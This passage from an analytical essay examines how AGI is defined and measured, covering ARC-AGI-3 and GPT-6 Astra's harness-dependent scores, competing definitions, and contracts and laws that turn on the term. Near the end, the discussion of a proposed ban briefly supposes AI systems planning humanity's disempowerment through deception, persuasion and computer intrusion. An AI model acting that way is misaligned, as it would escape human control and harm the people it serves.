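Chollet leaves out reflexes such as a baby's grasp because they matter only to someone building an artificial human body. He also leaves out language, arrows, cats and dogs because people have to learn about them. Both decisions seem sensible, but the makers of longer lists face the same kinds of decision. Chollet admits that psychologists are not certain which assumptions are innate.

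This list has the advantage of being much shorter than a list of everything people can do. But it covers only what people start with, and intelligence may involve more than efficient learning. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it.

### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

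Chollet turned his definition into a series of tests called ARC-AGI, now run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on it, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questioned whether this was evidence of intelligence. The foundation later came to believe that newer models had been trained on so many similar puzzles that they hardly needed to adapt to the test.

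The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. They use no words, numerals, pictures of familiar objects or conventions such as green for "go". The designers allow the games to rely on knowledge of objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. Their list leaves out number, which was on Chollet's 2019 list.

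Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. A typical person may therefore be unable to solve some of the games, even though the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of them. Six or more people solved many of the games. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and uses roughly the middle person's count as the baseline. This excludes people who didn't finish the level, so the reference group is more capable than the public as a whole.

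If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, its score is $(h/a)^2$, with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more than earlier ones, and the final score is an average over all the games in the test set. When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50%.

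Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The result depended on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The table gives Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

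| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | **62.7%** | 98.6% |

ARC Prize also found that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) says in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the foundation revised five of its figures soon after publishing them. But the news site EconoTimes still gave the same two main scores in late October.

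An earlier OpenAI model showed a similar difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the official set-up discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI's own set-up kept it. Chollet responded that a set-up is unfair if it was built for this test or contains knowledge of it. He accepts general settings available to every customer, if the settings and costs are reported.

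The Standard harness is useful for comparing models because it treats them all alike, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. A human player remembers her recent thoughts, whereas a model in the Standard harness forgets everything between moves except what is in its notes. Still, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows that a test of learning also depends on memory, which a list of abilities would count separately.

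ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that the foundation does not consider a near-perfect score proof of AGI, because the test covers only a limited set of closed environments. The foundation's much broader definition of AGI requires a system to acquire "any skill a human can" as efficiently as a human can, without specifying which skills those are. They include playing an unfamiliar game and inserting a plug, a task Astra could not do when it controlled a robot.

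### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

The computer scientist Pei Wang proposed in 1995 that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang means that the system has limited computing power, that new problems can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that these problems may involve things the system has never encountered. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger works under these conditions, whereas a program that sorts names alphabetically has a complete method and enough time to finish.

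On this view, two equally intelligent systems might have very different skills because their experiences or bodies differ. Wang therefore does not need a list of human abilities.

Legg and Hutter object to including limited resources in the definition of intelligence. They argue that the condition is unnecessary if every possible system has limited resources. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be strange to deny that machines built that way were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because it had a smaller brain.

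Wang requires a system to cope with problems for which it has too little knowledge or time. The example of the rat is a good argument against measuring intelligence as ability per gram of brain, but Wang doesn't use that measure. A far more powerful computer could also meet Wang's condition, since it would still face problems too large for it, but AIXI could not because it needs unlimited computation.

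Wang's definition is of limited use for defining human-level AI because it doesn't specify a human level. Rats also adapt despite having too little knowledge and time. To find out whether a machine adapts as well as a person, a tester must choose which situations to test, and that choice could affect the result, since a machine might do better than people in a stock market and worse in a kitchen.

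Michael Timothy Bennett, who also defines intelligence as adaptation, sets a higher standard. In a 2025 overview of the field, Bennett describes AGI as an artificial scientist, which would have to decide what to investigate, plan experiments and work out what causes what. This standard is attractive because science consists of finding out things nobody knows yet, so developers can't supply the answers in advance.

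But "scientist" is an occupation, so this resembles Nilsson's employment test with a single job. The work also varies widely between fields. A mathematician may need only pen and paper, while a field biologist has to wade through rivers and a chemist may notice a leak by its smell. Someone must decide whether an artificial scientist needs to do these things or can send a human assistant. The standard is also higher than what most people can do, since few have ever designed an experiment. And it may leave out things that nearly everyone can do, such as looking after a small child.

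### Are people general or specialised?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject human intelligence as a model of generality. They argue that people are good at what their ancestors needed to survive and fail to notice how much else they can't do. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is brilliant by human standards, but computers play far better, and it isn't difficult to write a program that can outplay him.

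They propose a different goal, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They also think specialised systems will usually do better than general ones, and that different AIs should handle tasks as unlike as protein folding and laundry.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to this view of human intelligence in December 2025. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as calling brains "extremely general" and accusing their side of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

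Both claims can be true. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could carry out any computer program by hand. But a laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish people from machines that nobody considers intelligent. A better reason to call people general is that they learned to fly aircraft and prove theorems with brains that evolved for neither, so their generality covers a wide range of problems, though far from all of them.

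Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the *No Free Lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally and neither method tries the same option twice. A similar result holds for learning. Suppose someone sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and must guess the third. If all eight sequences are equally likely, a sequence that starts with 0, 0 is as likely to end in 1 as in 0, so a person who expects patterns to continue will be right as often, on average, as one who expects them to break.

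The theorem shows that nobody can learn without making some assumptions, and that no method is best for every conceivable problem. "General" must therefore mean general over some range. But in the real world, some problems are more common than others. Dropped cups fall every time, so people who expect patterns to continue do better than those who don't. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight. The theorem also doesn't rule out a single machine that matches people at everything they do, since human tasks are a small and highly regular part of all possible problems.

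Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation on the grounds that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less to spend on each task as the number of tasks grows. This argument would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but it is weak because they often overlap, as arithmetic and physics do. The paper accepts that learning related tasks together can help. Experiments can show whether this benefit outweighs the effect of having less energy per task in a particular case. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beat a specialised robot model on some simulated household tasks.

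### Who decides what is important?

Goldfeder and colleagues describe their goal in two ways. In their summary, the system must be able to learn to exceed people at anything *important* that people can do. In their formal definition, it must be able to exceed people at *any* task they can do, and also learn tasks beyond human ability that have "utility". The formal definition therefore includes every human task and requires usefulness only for tasks that people can't do. To apply the summary, someone has to decide which human tasks are important.

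The paper acknowledges that it doesn't define utility or importance. It mentions economic value and agreement within society as possibilities, but leaves the choice to others on the grounds that its argument doesn't depend on it. The choice does matter to anyone applying the definition. If importance means economic value, the result is a list of paid work, which leaves out looking after one's own children. If it means agreement, people would have to vote or negotiate, and the answer could differ between countries.

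Measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing tasks. One system might learn a language in an hour and take a year to learn to cut hair, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, a tester has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. The tester also needs to know what each system had learned beforehand, because a system that has practised a million similar tasks will seem to learn the next one very quickly. Chollet's formula accounts for this earlier learning, which a measure of speed alone leaves out.

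The table shows what each proposal leaves for someone to choose.

| Proposal | Defining property | Remaining choice | Human capacities in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in all computable environments | Reference machine | None |
| Wang | Adapting with too little knowledge and resources | Situations in which to test it | None |
| Chollet | Learning skills efficiently | Tasks, their values and the priors | Human starting knowledge and human-relevant tasks |
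| Bennett | Being an artificial scientist | What a scientist must be able to do | Those that science requires |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning tasks quickly | Which tasks are useful or important | Any task, or any important task, that people can do |

Only the first two do without a list of human capacities, and we can't use either to determine when a machine has reached human level. That requires comparing the machine with people, and someone has to choose what to compare.

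A standard based on learning can be tested with new tasks, so unlike a fixed list of skills, it doesn't go out of date when people take up new skills such as programming. But a test can miss kinds of learning that take longer than the test itself. People can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about 20 minutes, for example, so a high score does not show whether a system could learn a trade over several years.

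## How much does the verdict on a system depend on the list?

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a separate score in each of ten domains, so anyone can add up the scores differently and see how much the choice of capacities affects the verdict. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models are much better, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but are a poor guide to AI today.

### One model, seven scores

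The table keeps the published score in every domain and changes only what counts. GPT-4's results are there for comparison.

| What counts | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| All ten, plus physical skill with a score of zero | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| All except memory storage and speed | 30% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5's five best domains | 36% | 84% |
| GPT-5's five worst domains | 18% | 30% |
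| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics | 60% | 96.7% |
| The weakest domain only | 0% | 0% |

Someone could plausibly defend most of these lists. A warehouse manager would want physical skill to count. Kyllonen thought speed was less relevant to machines, and someone who relies on a diary may not mind if a model relies on notes instead of storing memories. A university might care mainly about knowledge, literacy and mathematics. The two lists of five are included only to show the range. Depending on which half of the domains someone chose, they could report various scores from 30% to 84%.

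The zero for physical skill is an assumption, since the definition doesn't test it. But the total would not have moved far with any other score. If $n$ equally weighted items have an average of $m$, adding one more item with a score of $s$ changes the average by

$$\frac{s - m}{n + 1}.$$

GPT-5's score would fall by 5.2 points if $s$ is 0% and rise by 3.9 points if $s$ is 100%. Adding touch or movement to the list therefore changes the score by only a few points, as long as the score is an equally weighted average. An item's weight can matter more than whether it is on the list. If physical skill counted for half of the total and GPT-5 scored 0% on it, GPT-5's total would be 28.5%.

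If a system's overall score is its score in its weakest domain, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero because neither could store long-term memories. This rule would suit someone who needs a system with no serious gaps, but it is a poor way to track improvement, since it would have shown none while the average score more than doubled.

*A Definition of AGI* reports a system's score as an average across ten domains, but it equates AGI with a score of 100%, so a system must have full marks in every domain to qualify. GPT-5 had full marks in two, so it would fail whether or not physical skill were added to the list. Adding physical skill as an eleventh domain would change the verdict on a later model that had full marks in the original ten but could not control a hand, because its score would drop from 100% to 90.9%.

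### How many people would pass?

An all-of rule gives odd results when the candidates are people. Suppose that passing means scoring above the median on all ten of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues list. If the faculties were unrelated, each would be like a coin toss, and the share of people who passed would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Human abilities do go together, so more people would pass than that. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, exactly 1 person in 11 passes. To see why, treat each score as the sum of two equally important parts, a general part $G$ that is the same for all ten faculties and a specific part $S_i$ that is different for each:

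$$X_i = \frac{G + S_i}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A person is above the median on faculty $i$ when the specific part $S_i$ is greater than $-G$. They are above the median on all ten when $-G$ is smaller than all ten specific parts. These eleven numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance of being above the median on all ten is 1 in 11.

| Number of faculties | Pass if unrelated | Pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
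|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 9.1% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 8.3% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic and perhaps slightly low, since Bryan and Mayer found average correlations of 0.52 to 0.66 between broad abilities. At 0.6, about 1 person in 8 would pass. Adding an eleventh faculty, such as smell, for completeness lowers the share in every case, which makes "human-level" harder for humans to reach.

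The same calculation is a problem for Burnell and colleagues' claim that a system that beats the median on every faculty in their framework can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty taken separately, but the half that the system matches is different each time. The system matches a particular person on every faculty only if that person scores below it on all ten. By symmetry, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outscore only 1 person in 11 on all of them. Another 1 in 11 would beat it on all of them, and the remaining 9 in 11 would be better at some and worse at others.

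To match half of the sample on all ten faculties, the system would have to be at about the 86th percentile on each if the correlations between faculties were 0.5, or the 93rd if the faculties were unrelated. Burnell and colleagues' statement would also be right if it were about an average of the ten scores, but they chose not to average them. Their claim that a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty can match "almost anyone" in the sample is safer. No more than 1% of people can beat such a system on any one faculty, so no more than 10% can beat it on at least one. However, with correlations of 0.5, only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

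Burnell and colleagues also say that a system below the median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". In the example, that description fits 10 people out of 11, yet someone at the 45th percentile for attention has nothing wrong with them. A lower threshold would fit the researchers' reasoning better, since they want to rule out systems with a serious weakness. About three-quarters of people would reach the 5th percentile on all ten faculties if the correlations between faculties were 0.5, and about 60% would if the faculties were unrelated.

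There is still a case for requiring the median on every capacity. A person with a poor memory can avoid jobs that depend on it, and a company can hire someone else to keep the records. Millions of people may use the same AI system for every kind of task, so they will run into each of its weak points. The requirement therefore makes sense for testing whether a machine could stand in for whichever typical person is needed. But few people reach the median on everything, so "human-level" is a misleading name for that standard.

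### The claims of September 2026

Public announcements that AGI has arrived seldom come with a list of capacities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", as The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports. In the same post, he mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors that OpenAI had used for training and 400,000 more to come. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* treats the post as a sales pitch and adds that Huang had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. His commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the claim false. The bigger problem is that nobody can check the claim without knowing what he meant by AGI.

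Huang had made a similar claim in March, that time in reply to the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition. According to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, Fridman asked about a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered "I think it's now", and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever. He put the odds of 100,000 such systems building Nvidia at zero. Fridman's list had one item, and Huang made it easier to meet by allowing the company to fail soon afterwards.

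In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now". He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but people turned out to have their own definitions, and AGI became "this blurry thing". His prediction depends on how people use the word, so it could come true because the models improve or because people lower their thresholds.

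AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a firmer remark by Brockman, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and notes that neither he nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, an organisation of AGI researchers, checked Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. It found that none of these tests was generally accepted. For some, including Turing's, its only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed parts of general intelligence.

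Astra's available scores vary widely by subject. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. Astra would look close to human-level on a list limited to mathematics, but not on one that included folding cloth or inserting a plug.

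Another list, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, has ten tasks. They treat success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system is general, and Marcus cited the tasks in response to Huang. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Hardly any person could do eight of the ten, so a machine could fail most of them and still match nearly everyone alive. The tasks may still be a good way to recognise a very powerful machine.

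AGI Society also asks which system is being compared. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof still needed scrutiny by independent experts when the society wrote. The society treats the work as evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but points out that abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily all belong to Astra.

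### What the disputants disagree about

Some of these disputes are about which capacities belong on the list. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can then attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. The AI researcher Joscha Bach disagrees, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn without reading the entire internet and would need far less computing power. They could accept all the same test results and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because only Bach requires efficient learning.

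Brockman and his interviewer had a smaller disagreement of this kind. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman thought it mattered little whether a system stores memories in its network or in a notepad, as long as it learns from people and adapts to their needs. *A Definition of AGI* treats some workarounds of this sort as ways of hiding a missing ability. If a model's notes worked perfectly, the choice between these views could change its score by up to ten points.

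Other disputes are about evidence. In February 2026, the journal *Nature* published an essay which argued that human-level AI already exists. Its writers were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. They do not rely on a single decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

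- at the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation;
- at the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters;
- at the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his co-authors conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, since few people reach it either, and so avoid the mistake of demanding more from a machine than from a person. People judge each other in a similar way. Nobody tests a new colleague on everything before deciding that she is intelligent, and if she has a physics degree, people usually assume that she can count the chairs in a room.

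That assumption is much less safe for machines, whose abilities seem to group differently. A model can do very well at olympiad problems and badly at a simple puzzle presented as a picture. The tiers are therefore strong evidence for the abilities they cover and weaker evidence for those they leave out, such as learning a job over several months. Chen and his co-authors have a good case if "general" means able to handle a wide range of intellectual problems, but their tiers don't establish that a system is "human-level" if that means matching people on each of ten faculties.

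Goertzel's doubts about Astra are also partly about evidence. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark would usually support calling a system human-level, since a machine that can do whatever one capable researcher can do has matched a human. Judges could test the second by comparing original work by people and by Astra without knowing which is which. But the critics would first have to say how good the work must be, because most people never produce anything that a stranger would call inspired.

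A last disagreement is about what understanding requires, which no test result can resolve. The philosopher Edward Feser has long argued that a machine that manipulates symbols only simulates thought, because the symbols have meaning only for the people who use it. He could accept every result in Chen's first two tiers and still deny that the models are intelligent. Critics of the essay have also objected that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know what they trained them to do, whereas nobody built the human mind.

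These objections are close to Searle's, and they do not affect a comparison of performance. Changing the list would not satisfy Feser, because he questions whether a machine's correct answer is a sign of any mental capacity.

### Who should choose the list?

Most of the people who have proposed lists work for AI companies or study AI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that this is a political problem as well as a technical one. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means saying that it is worth having. People who define AGI therefore rely on a view of what is valuable, often without stating it.

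Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such choices throughout the field. OpenAI's Charter counts economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find especially puzzling because physical tasks, such as folding towels, are no harder to measure than mental ones. Most tests examine one system working alone, although people solve many problems in groups. Most definitions also treat intelligence as skill in reaching goals and leave out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this omission encourages companies to build machines that cannot question their orders.

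A list can also exclude people. Critics have long accused intelligence tests of racism and of bias against disabled people, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect lists for AI to inherit some of these faults. Under the scoring in *A Definition of AGI*, a deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for hearing and some of those for working memory, so she would fall well short of the "well-educated adult" who represents 100%. The definition is meant for scoring machines, but many real people don't fit the standard person it describes.

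They propose giving a say to the people AI will affect, especially those it is likely to harm. They do not think it is enough for experts to publish the reasons for their choices. They draw a comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of its summaries for policymakers. Outsiders can read how the panel made its choices, but few know enough about carbon accounting to propose an alternative. They accept that specialist knowledge is indispensable, so they do not want a referendum on every question. They mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people studies and debates an issue, as ways to combine expertise with public participation. They also doubt whether the idea of AGI is worth keeping.

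The argument is convincing on its main point, because no measurement can show whether caring for a child should count as much as writing software. But once someone states a purpose, a list can be wrong regardless of anyone's values. For example, a list for judging whether machines can replace nurses has to include lifting patients.

Experts have other advantages over a citizens' assembly. They know that a test of reasoning may actually measure eyesight, and that a correlation in people may not hold in models. They can fix a list before anyone knows how the latest system will score, which makes it harder for a company to campaign for items that suit its product. An assembly would take months, and two assemblies might well choose different lists. But independence matters at least as much as knowledge, and many of the relevant experts work for companies that benefit from a particular verdict.

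It would be sensible for the public to decide the purpose and for independent specialists to design the tests. Care workers and their patients are well placed to say that comforting a frightened person is part of the job. A psychologist can then work out how to test it, and an engineer can make sure the test doesn't depend on the quality of a robot's loudspeaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably want the public involved in the later stages too, because small technical decisions, such as how many points to give each item, can change the result.

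### When a contract or a law depends on the definition

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI" technologies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from then on. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for such a contract. According to a press report that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

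A profit test is easy to apply, but it has very little to do with human capacities. A program that only traded shares could pass it if it traded well enough, while a system that could do everything a person can do might fail if competitors sold something similar and drove the price down.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature announcement. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement. Microsoft (2025) said OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. If the panel's list of required capacities had included physical skills, the payments could have continued for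 years longer than if it had covered only what a person does at a computer.

Even the public descriptions of the standard differed on this point. Fortune summarises OpenAI's definition as the ability to do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. The Charter does not contain the word "cognitive" and requires systems to outperform humans, not just equal them. Adding "cognitive" excludes physical jobs such as roofing and dishwashing from the comparison, so a panel would have had to know whether the definition included it.

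In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) states that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. The new terms had other purposes, such as letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been the main reason for the change. But two companies with a lot at stake had tried a verbal definition, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling on a fixed end date. About four months later, Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI, his employer, would have had a financial reason to make that claim, and Microsoft to dispute it.

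Legislators now face a similar problem. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law, which has not passed, to ban artificial superintelligence. Most people use that term for AI far beyond any human. But Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also applies it to systems that only match people's cognitive abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and to any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that the full text was not yet public, so the bill itself may be more precise.

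Under the summary's wording, a court would have to decide which humans to use for the comparison, which tasks to include and how many make a broad range. GPT-5's scores show how far apart the two sides could be. A prosecutor could cite its 96.7% on knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which cover much of what schools teach, while the company's lawyer could cite its 57% on ten domains or its zero for storing memories. The prosecutor might reply that anyone can easily add a database of notes. The word "cognitive" presumably excludes strength, but it doesn't settle whether controlling a hand counts.

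The summary's second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It doesn't require comparing a system with people, but it is still hard to apply because nobody can safely run the obvious test. It does help identify the abilities that matter to a legislator who fears losing control of AI, such as deception, persuasion and breaking into computers. The ability to keep a musical rhythm is irrelevant to that concern.

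Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science to argue that, when a mistake would do serious harm, the people who set a standard should consider who would suffer from each kind of mistake. A ban may forbid harmless products if its list of capacities is too short, and could leave a dangerous system legal if the list is so long that the system lacks one item, such as recognising a tune. In the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the harm from either mistake would have been mostly financial, so the same list is unlikely to suit both the agreement and a ban.

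A vague definition of human-level AI does little harm while machines are far from meeting it. In 1970, nobody had to decide whether general intelligence included greasing a car, because no machine could do that or understand Shakespeare. GPT-5 fell short of 100% whether or not the list included physical skill. But if a model had full marks on everything else, the inclusion of physical skill would determine whether a company owed its partner money or had broken the law.
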